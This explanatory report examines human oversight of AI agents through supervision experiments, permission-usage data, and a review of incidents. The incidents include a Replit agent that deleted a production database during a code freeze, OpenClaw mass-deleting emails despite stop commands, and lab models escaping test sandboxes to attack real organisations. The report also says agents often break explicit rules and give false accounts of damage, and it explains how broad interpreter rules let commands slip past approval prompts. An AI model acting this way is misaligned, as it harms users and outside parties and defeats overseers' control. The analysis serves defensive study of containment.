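Watching an agent work has an advantage over reviewing the work afterwards, because the person can still step in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on web pages with *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Examples are a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data and a page that makes optional registration look compulsory. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For another eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the task. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

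According to the paper's text, people did better when supervising on 14 of the 16 designs, but its table shows them doing better on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. Some gains were large. People avoided the ticked box 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising. For a confusingly worded question, the rates were 46% and 82%.

But much of this success may be due to the agent. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator did the same tasks without a supervisor. It avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Supervised runs succeeded at least 91% of the time on the 11 that Operator had avoided by itself. On the five where it asked the user, the success rate averaged 54% and ranged from 25% to 82%. People working without the agent succeeded on those five 33% of the time, so the pause to ask probably helped. Still, people went along with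 the manipulation in nearly half of the cases where their judgement was needed.

Participants also often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping avoided the trap even when they hadn't noticed it. But they lost nothing by abandoning an imaginary purchase, and a developer with a deadline would be slower to abandon a task.

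Participants saw less when they supervised the agent than when they did the tasks themselves. They said they had noticed something manipulative in 41% of the tasks they did alone and 34% of those they supervised. The difference is small, but their explanations support it. Several had looked only at the item the agent chose, or only at the tab it opened, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Following the agent through the interface also took up time and attention that participants could have used to judge whether it was acting as it should. The interface showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between the two, often missing an action as they did. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

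*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising these agents, with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person was involved. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the rest. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for judgement.

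This is an argument for putting effort into the set-up, before the agent starts, and it fits the results of the approval experiments.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments and the lowest detection rate. Only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent, although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks.

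### From faulty work to crossed boundaries

Most of these experiments tested whether people notice when an agent does its job badly. Containment fails when an agent does something it shouldn't have been able to do, which can happen even when it does its job well.

Suppose that, while repairing the failing test in the order-system example, the agent also copies some customer records to an outside address. A reviewer could read every changed line and run every sensible test without finding the leak. Skill with Python would not help expose this kind of silent defect.

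A review would also come too late to prevent the leak. When an action can't be undone, the review's catch rate measures only how often people learn of a breach.

However, a crossed boundary may be easier to spot than a programming error if the reviewer has the full log. Finding the fault in the gym timetable meant working out what should happen when one class ends as another begins. Seeing that a command wrote to a folder outside the project usually takes only the path and an accurate idea of where the project ends. The 39% from the programming study could therefore be too pessimistic for someone with a complete log, but it is surely too optimistic for someone who reads a four-claim summary. The log also has to exist and be accessible to the reviewer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society report on human oversight of agents, recommends that organisations require access to the records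 relevant to an incident.

The contrast between silent and visible failures also applies to sandboxing. When a sandbox blocks a command, an error appears, which gives the overseer a reason to look more closely. Without a sandbox, the same command succeeds with no error message, and people in these experiments tended to take the lack of visible problems as a good sign.

Experienced users seem to recognise part of the problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, including agents overstepping the authority users gave them. They then presented these failures as scenarios to 73 people who use agents. Participants thought the failures they rated as most severe were also the hardest to notice, but the study didn't test whether they would notice them. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure that the fewest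 participants reported encountering. It may be rare, or it may have happened to some of them without their knowing.

An experiment on reviewing could settle some of this. Yan's study of permission rules included planted overreach, but participants saw it as requests to approve. At the end, they also reviewed a list of the actions that had run and marked each one as fine, unwanted or uncertain. The same format could test whether reviewers notice when an agent finishes its task correctly but reads one file, or contacts one address, outside its limits. Some reviewers would get the agent's summary, some the trace and some the full log. Runs in which the agent stayed within its limits would give the false-alarm rate. If reviewers with the log caught most of the violations and those with the summary caught almost none, the remedy would be fairly easy, because a simple program can pick out the paths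 and addresses that are outside the limits.

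## Usage logs: what people approve and configure in practice

People in experiments supervise an agent because a researcher has asked them to. Usage logs cover people doing their own work on their own files, and in far larger numbers. In August 2026, in the post that announced auto mode as the default, Anthropic published several figures on how people use Claude Code:

- Users approve 97% of permission prompts.
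- When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.
- 62% of users have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click "approve" by reflex. In March, the company had put the rate at 93%, so the reported refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could better models, a different mix of users, or a change in how the company counts approvals.

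The 97% also leaves out many of the actions agents take. In manual mode, Claude Code runs without asking both a set of read-only commands and commands that match a saved allow rule. The actions it does ask about are therefore probably riskier than average, which makes the high approval rate a little more worrying. Sessions in bypass mode produce almost no prompts, so the figure may also leave out the people who supervise their agents least.

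The 62% combines two very different choices. Picking "don't ask again" for a test command removes one dull prompt, whereas bypass mode removes nearly all of them. The 25% is easier to interpret, but it doesn't account for where those sessions ran. A bypass session inside a locked-down container may be better contained than a session with prompts on an ordinary laptop.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users do read some of what they approve. Plans are in plain language and concern what the user wants, and sending one back wastes little work because none has started. But plans are probably wrong far more often than commands are dangerous, so the higher rejection rate doesn't by itself show that users pay closer attention to plans. It doesn't show independent judgement either. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts made choices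 with an agent's help, and 86% of the time they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### What a rule for Python allows

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule such as "Bash(python:*)", which approves every command that starts with "python". Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one, but if they are percentages of users with a rule, about one active user in five has a rule like the Python one.

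Python is an *interpreter*, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives, so the rule puts no limit on what the command does. If an agent proposes deleting several folders with the shell's own delete command, the user gets a prompt. If it proposes a one-line Python command that deletes the same folders, the rule matches because the command starts with "python", and the folders are deleted without a prompt. A deny rule against the shell's delete command wouldn't match the Python command. Python can also read a password file, send its contents to an outside address, or start any other program on the computer. An agent may use Python to delete files without trying to evade the rules, since a short script is a normal way to tidy up files.

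A sandbox, a container or a restricted database account would still limit what the Python command could do, so the rule may make little difference to a developer who has one of these. But it removes most of the protection for a developer who relies on prompts.

Auto mode suspends such rules, although Anthropic concedes that its list of them will be incomplete. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A careful developer who leaves auto mode to check a production change by hand also restores the old Python rule, so some of the commands they meant to check could run without a prompt.

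These rules may be popular partly because "it can run Python" sounds like permission to use a familiar tool, much like "it can run the tests". Some users probably haven't thought of it as permission for everything Python can do. But developers know Python, and Anthropic says that many set up such rules for convenience. Settings files record only the rules, so the logs don't show which users misjudged them and which understood them and accepted the risk.

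### Permission settings in public repositories

Researchers outside Anthropic can see some of these settings, because developers sometimes publish them by including them in a project. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 files of personal Claude Code settings from public GitHub repositories and counted the rules in them:

| Commands the agent may run without a prompt | Share of files |
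| --- | --- |
| Any "find" command (searches for files) | 29.0% |
| Any "rm" command (deletes files) | 22.2% |
| Any "curl" command (fetches or sends data over the internet) | 21.3% |
| Any "git push" command (uploads code to a repository) | 19.7% |
| Any Python command | 14.5% |
| Any Node.js command (runs JavaScript) | 14.4% |

The rule allowing "find" is the most likely to reflect a misunderstanding. People know "find" as a way to search for files, but it can also run another command on the files it finds. Someone who allows it may not realize that the agent can then use it to delete files without a prompt. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the 22.2% who allowed every "rm" command, since that command only deletes files. They may trust the agent, or count on Git to restore what it deletes.

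Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule of any kind.

Some users may have accepted broad rules that the product suggested. UpGuard notes that the rule Claude Code offers to save may cover a command with any arguments. OpenCode, another coding agent, saves narrower rules. Its "always allow" option looks the command up in a dictionary of about 130 entries and saves something like "git commit *" instead of approving every Git command, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code. The breadth of people's rules therefore depends partly on the product, but not entirely, because Anthropic's 49.5% counts rules that users created manually.

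UpGuard's sample may not be representative. Developers normally keep this settings file out of shared repositories, so the people in the sample may be less careful or less experienced than most. UpGuard also sells security services. It counted files rather than people, so one person may be counted several times.

The configuration files that teams deliberately share contain mostly instructions. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,853 repositories configured for AI coding tools. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md were the most common kind of configuration, while at most a fifth of the repositories set up for Claude Code contained a settings file. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found declared permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%), compared with 33% of the files that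 configure GitHub's automation service.

That contrast may be misleading. Madatha calls the program that searched for permissions fragile, and the 6,145 files include instruction files, which aren't where Claude Code's permission rules go. Many developers keep their rules in a personal folder, and some companies set them centrally, so a public repository without permission rules doesn't show that its developers work without them.

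When developers write "never do this" in an instruction file, there is usually no deny rule they could have written instead. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls and found that only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a control that could enforce them, depending on how closely the control had to fit. A deny rule can enforce "Never run npm publish", which names a command, but the built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they match commands and file paths and don't check a commit for passwords.

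The estimate is rough because a language model did most of the matching, with two security practitioners checking a sample, and the search missed about a third of the rules in the files. Still, it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Yan calls the instruction file a "write-only channel" because enforced and unenforced rules look the same in it, and the developer gets no sign of which are which.

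### What a 97% approval rate can show

Two overseers with the same approval rate can catch very different numbers of dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous, and each overseer refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97%. The first overseer refuses exactly the dangerous ones. The second refuses 30 at random, so it catches an average of 0.9 dangerous requests (3% of 30) and has a 40% chance of catching none.

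The approval rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate. If *r* is the share of all requests that the overseer refuses and *d* the share that are dangerous, then

catch rate ≤ *r* / *d*.

With *r* at 3%, an overseer could reject every dangerous request if 3% of requests were dangerous, but at most 30% of them if 10% were. Unless more than 3% of requests were dangerous, which seems unlikely, the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users let dangerous requests through. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Those agents do many kinds of work, and irreversible actions aren't always dangerous, but the figure gives some idea of the scale. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overeager actions when it tested its automated reviewer.

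The same 97% approval rate would be terrible where threats are common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a player who approved 97% of commands could have caught at most 9% of the threats. Across some 409,000 decisions, players caught about two-thirds of the threats on average. They knew that threats were coming, which Wauters says is very different from ordinary work.

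The case for inattention therefore rests much more on Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, than on the 97%.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Logs can be more informative when the actions in them are graded, as in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. A model scored the severity of the harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

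Unrequested harm of severity level 7 or above occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

However, direct evidence shows that some users choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but switches to checking each tool call by hand for production infrastructure. If many people work like this engineer, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two kinds of approval were equally good, because a session that never touches production can hardly cause production-level harm.

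The percentages are also hard to compare because both are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto ones. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 of the flagged auto sessions (2.4%) would be harmful, so auto mode would have produced more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The true numbers could just as easily favour auto mode by more than the percentages suggest. Anthropic's post gives neither the number of sessions nor the share that its systems flagged.

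It's also unclear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions a person approved at a prompt. Some may have run under a saved rule for Python, without anyone seeing them. Setting such rules aside would still be an advantage of auto mode. But part of the gap would then be due to the rules rather than careless clicking, and developers could close that part by deleting a line from a settings file.

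The flagged sessions come from real work, and they support the same conclusion as the tester experiment. They can't establish whether auto mode prevents harm, or how much.

### Habituation or justified trust

If people approve more as they gain experience, they may have stopped checking or learned that the agent is usually right. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using reviews of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone reviews before they are added. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

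They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten stages, or deciles:

| | First decile | Last decile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

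Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation for rising approvals. Comments fell by 22% as approvals rose, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because comments measure the problems a reviewer raised, not how carefully the reviewer read the code. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong will approve the code with few comments. Better code would therefore also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers were just as attentive.

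The approval figures also fit either account. If 75% of pull requests are bad, a reviewer who approves 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones approves 27.5% overall. If the agents improve until 58% are bad, a reviewer with the same standards approves about 43%. But the approval rate also rises to about 43% if the agents don't improve and the reviewer starts approving 25% of the bad ones.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. That fits habituation to agents, but at least as well fits the agents having improved. The typical size of agents' pull requests barely changed, so reviewers weren't simply approving smaller changes.

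The best evidence for habituation is that a person's number of past reviews predicted approval better than the date did. If agents had simply improved over those seven months, the date should have mattered more. But experienced people may learn which jobs suit an agent and how to describe them, so the code they review could improve faster than agents do in general. The median of 17 reviews per person also makes it hard to separate experience from the passage of time.

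Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so the increase may reflect a growing backlog and is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code. When each agent was analysed separately, the rise in approval was clear only for GitHub Copilot. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the 95% intervals included zero.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks a measure of the code's quality. It is good evidence that reviewers came to approve agents' code more readily, but it doesn't establish whether they had stopped looking or had good reason to trust the code. The share of approved changes that later needed fixing would help distinguish these explanations, since it should have grown if reviewers had stopped looking and stayed level or fallen if their trust was justified. Both explanations are probably partly true.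 Even in the last decile, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests, so they were not approving changes automatically.

### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy gives a more favourable account of what experienced users do. It measured how often people ran Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval and how often they interrupted a *turn*, the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

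People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. People who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users, instead of approving each step, let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

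This is plausible, but interruptions could also rise when people switch to automatic approval even if they pay less attention overall. People who get a prompt before each action can redirect the agent by refusing, but without prompts they have to interrupt it.

The reasons for interrupting matter as well. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
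| --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections may have stopped an agent from overreaching, but the list of reasons for interrupting doesn't include stopping a dangerous action as a separate item. The interruptions are decent evidence that people follow the task, but much weaker evidence that they watch for commands that act outside the project folder or requests to unfamiliar addresses.

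The most experienced users were unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the beginning. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it came out had averaged about five a day. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the old default of manual approval pushed newcomers towards approving each step. The two trends are also averages over groups of users, so they don't show that people interrupt more in the sessions they've set to approve everything.

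Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop could reflect justified trust. It also shows why interventions are hard to use as a measure of attention, since people step in less when there is less to correct.

Data from another company, the software analytics vendor Jellyfish, doesn't settle whether people monitor long runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from the company's customers. It classes a turn as having low supervision if the person was active for no more than 30% of the time, which was true of 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest 0.1%. But Jellyfish counts a turn as over when the person types something, so a long turn necessarily contains little typing. Someone who read the log for an hour would look the same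 in this data as someone who was away from the computer.

Some experienced users don't watch their agents all the time. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck that they usually run three or four sessions at once and check in when needed. One of the engineer's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. This fits the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which real-time monitoring was rare.

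Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and says that what matters is whether people can step in when they need to. The experiments on approval give good support to the argument against such rules, but whether the ability to step in is enough depends on what can go wrong. A permission prompt holds an action back until the user answers, while an interruption has to arrive before the action finishes. If an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, a person who checks every ten minutes can stop it and lose very little. If it deletes a folder, the command may take less than a second. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings, which apply even when the engineers are asleep.

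## Incident reports: boundaries that operators believed in

People who have just lost a database to an AI agent often explain what they thought would stop it if it went wrong. Usage logs record what people approved but seldom show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file systems, apparently the largest such collection so far. Its counts show which safeguards failed, and a few well-documented cases show what the operators were relying on.

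### The 290 reports

The reports date from 2024 to 2026 and cover 13 agents; 97 are about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the agent correctly performed a destructive action that the user had explicitly asked for.

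Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed damage. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 point out a flaw without showing that it caused harm. The researchers worked through 100 reports by hand to develop their labels, then had an agent draft labels for the others, which they reviewed. Many reports have more than one cause, so these categories overlap:

| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
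| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission policy absent, badly set or bypassed | 204 | 70% |
| User had turned prompts off, chosen "always allow" or tired of approving | 80 | 28% |
| Agent broke an explicit rule | 56 | 19% |
| Sandbox absent or defeated | 41 | 14% |
| User approved a request whose effect wasn't apparent | 31 | 11% |

Most of the collection therefore concerns permissions, and 105 reports (36%) involve the user's role in approving actions. The 70% figure should be read with care because it also includes policies that were too strict. For example, Gemini's agent blocked all access outside the project, so it couldn't install software, and some users responded by turning its protections off.

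These are causes rather than beliefs, but two groups of reports come close to recording a belief. In the 56 cases of rule-breaking, someone had written a rule and presumably expected it to have some effect. In 38 of them, the agent had the rule in its context and broke it anyway. One agent later said that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28, the rule had dropped out of the context during a long session or when the harness shortened the transcript.

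In the other group, of 77 reports, a policy covered the agent's built-in tools but not its shell commands. A user might block the file-reading tool from opening a file, and the agent would print it from the shell. This is the reverse of the password-folder mistake in Claude Code, and someone who knew about one gap could still miss the other.

Zhong and colleagues also describe an approval prompt that gave the user very little information. They asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It included an option to turn off future prompts for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place.

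Of the 180 reports that made clear whether the damage was reversible, 40% described damage that nobody could fully undo. The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user commits them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. This is good protection against losses like the deleted family photos. But YoloFS can't take back a secret that the agent has read, so reading still depends on permissions. It also protects only files on the user's machine, and in the four cases that follow, the harm was in a hosted database, a mailbox and other organisations' systems.

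### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. After Lemkin declared a freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

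Fortune describes the "code and action freeze" as a protective measure meant to prevent changes to production systems, which makes it sound like a software control. Other accounts describe only instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) refers to instructions not to change any code without permission. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reproduces a press article, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. Whatever Lemkin had set up, it didn't protect the database, because the deletion went through.

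It's less clear how much faith he had in the freeze. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, complaining that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. He already had evidence that a freeze didn't hold, yet the agent could still change the production database. Perhaps the earlier lapses had affected only code, which is easy to restore, and he didn't expect one to reach the data. Or he may have known the risk and carried on because the work was going well.

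Lemkin had relied on a freeze that didn't work, and he then seems to have given up on a rollback that existed. The agent told him that it couldn't undo the deletion, and The Stack notes that he appeared to believe it, although Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit did recover the data. Both times, Lemkin went by his conversation with the agent instead of checking the platform. Agents are unreliable sources on such points. In the 152 reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

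According to Geeks Around Globe, Replit's chief executive apologised and the company introduced database separation and safer rollback. Separating the agent's working database from the production one would also have protected the online shop's orders, and it doesn't depend on the agent respecting a freeze.

### An inbox and an instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She also told it "don't action until I tell you to," according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

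The agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot shows that Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes.

Yue believed the agent would wait for her, and she had some reason to, since the same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. But nothing forced it to wait. By her account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the shortened transcript no longer contained her instruction. *How Agents Ask for Permission* has a category for systems like this, where the only enforcement is the agent's best effort to comply.

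Her attempt to stop it had the same weakness. She may have expected "STOP OPENCLAW" to halt the agent immediately, but her messages appear to have reached it as more text, and they didn't interrupt the commands. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent apologised afterwards and said it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. This is another written instruction, which might survive compaction better than one in the conversation but would still work only if the agent followed it. Yue's precautions before the accident were also edits to text. She had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files. She only wanted suggestions, so a connection that could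 read the mailbox but not change it would have been enough.

### Test environments that were supposed to be sealed

The other two cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the models. Both companies switch off some of the usual safeguards when they test how well their models can attack computer systems, so they rely heavily on the isolation of the test environment.

Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, and says that neither company knew about it. In six test runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents were in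 April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

The operators mistakenly believed that the models were cut off from the internet, and told them "You have no internet access." For much of the time, the models took the real systems for part of the exercise. That doesn't fully excuse them, since one continued its attack after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead. That instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas the false statement gives the model a reason to explain away evidence that it has access.

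Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had depended mostly on one safeguard, the way the test environment was set up. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the set-up before every evaluation, and it has added a classifier that can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs, so it isn't relying on the new wording for containment. The company also describes a later incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers knew a Claude model had internet access, because they had deliberately provided it, and the model still took unauthorised actions online.

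OpenAI ran these tests in a real sandbox that the company had tested. The sandbox had no general internet access, but the agents could reach an internet-connected internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models escaped through previously unknown flaws in that service. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

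OpenAI had several chances to correct its belief that the agents were contained. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and getting internet access that it shouldn't have had. In early July the package service broke down under the agents' activity, and the security team opened an incident, closed a known hole and rebuilt the service. But the people leading that response didn't know how significant the earlier observations were, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had escaped containment again. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the escape, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

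The company also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but the estimate is for its current system rather than the one it had in July.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of its more capable models. It has also added network controls meant to stop a single compromised service from opening a way to the internet. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

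### The same mistakes in different settings

For each operator, the table lists what it relied on and a limit that would have blocked the agent's route. Some of these limits are easy to propose in hindsight, and OpenAI's agents might have found another way out.

| Case | What the operator relied on | What was actually in the way | A firmer limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | A declared freeze | Nothing at the database | A separate database for the agent |
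| Email | An instruction to wait | Nothing, once the instruction was lost | Read-only access to the mailbox |
| Anthropic's tests | An environment with no internet access | Nothing, since the connection was open | A network block, checked before each run |
| OpenAI's tests | A tested sandbox | A sandbox with a link to a connected service | A package service with no internet connection of its own |

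Lemkin and Yue both believed that an instruction limited what their agent could do. As Yan says of Yue's case, an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. The mistake is easy to keep making because each week without incident seems to confirm the belief. Yue grew more confident with every such week in the test inbox, but those weeks only showed that the agent was complying. A better test would have been to ask it to delete one worthless message and see whether anything other than the agent prevented the deletion.

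The laboratories assumed that their test systems were isolated. Anthropic and Irregular hadn't checked that they were. The Week's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacked other firms during tests, company says* quotes The Wall Street Journal as saying that Claude "simply wandered out of systems where the sandbox didn't exist". OpenAI had checked its sandbox but underestimated what could be reached through the one connection it permitted. Ordinary users can make both mistakes. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues examined in detail, only Codex and Cursor turned a sandbox on by default, and a permitted address can be a way out of any sandbox.

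OpenAI also monitored its agents' reasoning, which is a good safeguard, but the monitoring didn't cover these agents. A manager who knew about it could have wrongly concluded that it did, especially in a large organisation, where the person who knows about the exception may be on another team.

Experts made all of these mistakes. Yue called hers a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. The staff of Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI know far more about agents than most developers do, and they were running tests to find out how dangerous the models were. Experts may set up better safeguards, but they still have to test whether a particular connection is currently open. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model attempt to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the evaluation begins.

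### Who reports an incident, and when

Reports of failures can't show how often safeguards fail. If a sandbox stops a deletion, the developer sees an error message and has no reason to write a blog post. Zhong and colleagues' collection has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. In 28% of its reports, the user had given up or grown tired of approving, while 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The similarity of these figures doesn't show whether turning off prompts adds much risk, because they cover different agents, periods and settings.

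Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs, which puts the rate at six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had an open connection that the model never used. In those cases, the operators would have been just as wrong about the isolation, and nothing would have alerted them. A count of incidents therefore misses most of the false beliefs that did no harm, although these are just as relevant to whether operators understand their own containment.

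People are also more likely to report damage they can see. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, users noticed the problem at once in 83% of the cases where the researchers could tell. The share for all such problems may be lower, because people who never find out that an agent leaked a password don't report it.

Fame has a similar effect. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, largely because of her job (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). If an accountant had lost the same emails, few people would probably have heard about it. The four cases show that experts can make these mistakes, but not that they make them as often as other people. Retelling can also exaggerate the details. Windows Central reported the deletion of hundreds of emails, while a speaker whom Ahmed quotes told an industry conference that the agent had deleted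 Yue's "entire inbox". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures of laboratory cases within nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry.

The operators' beliefs are harder to establish than the damage, because nearly all the evidence comes from what operators said afterwards. People who say "I told it not to" may have trusted the instruction, or may have taken a chance that they would rather not admit to. Companies that didn't check whether an environment was isolated also have a motive to say they believed it was, because that sounds better than admitting they didn't check.

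The main outside investigation so far covers little of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Both ranges leave out the warning signs in May and the discovery on 19 July, which bear most on what OpenAI's staff knew. The evidence for those events is OpenAI's own account.

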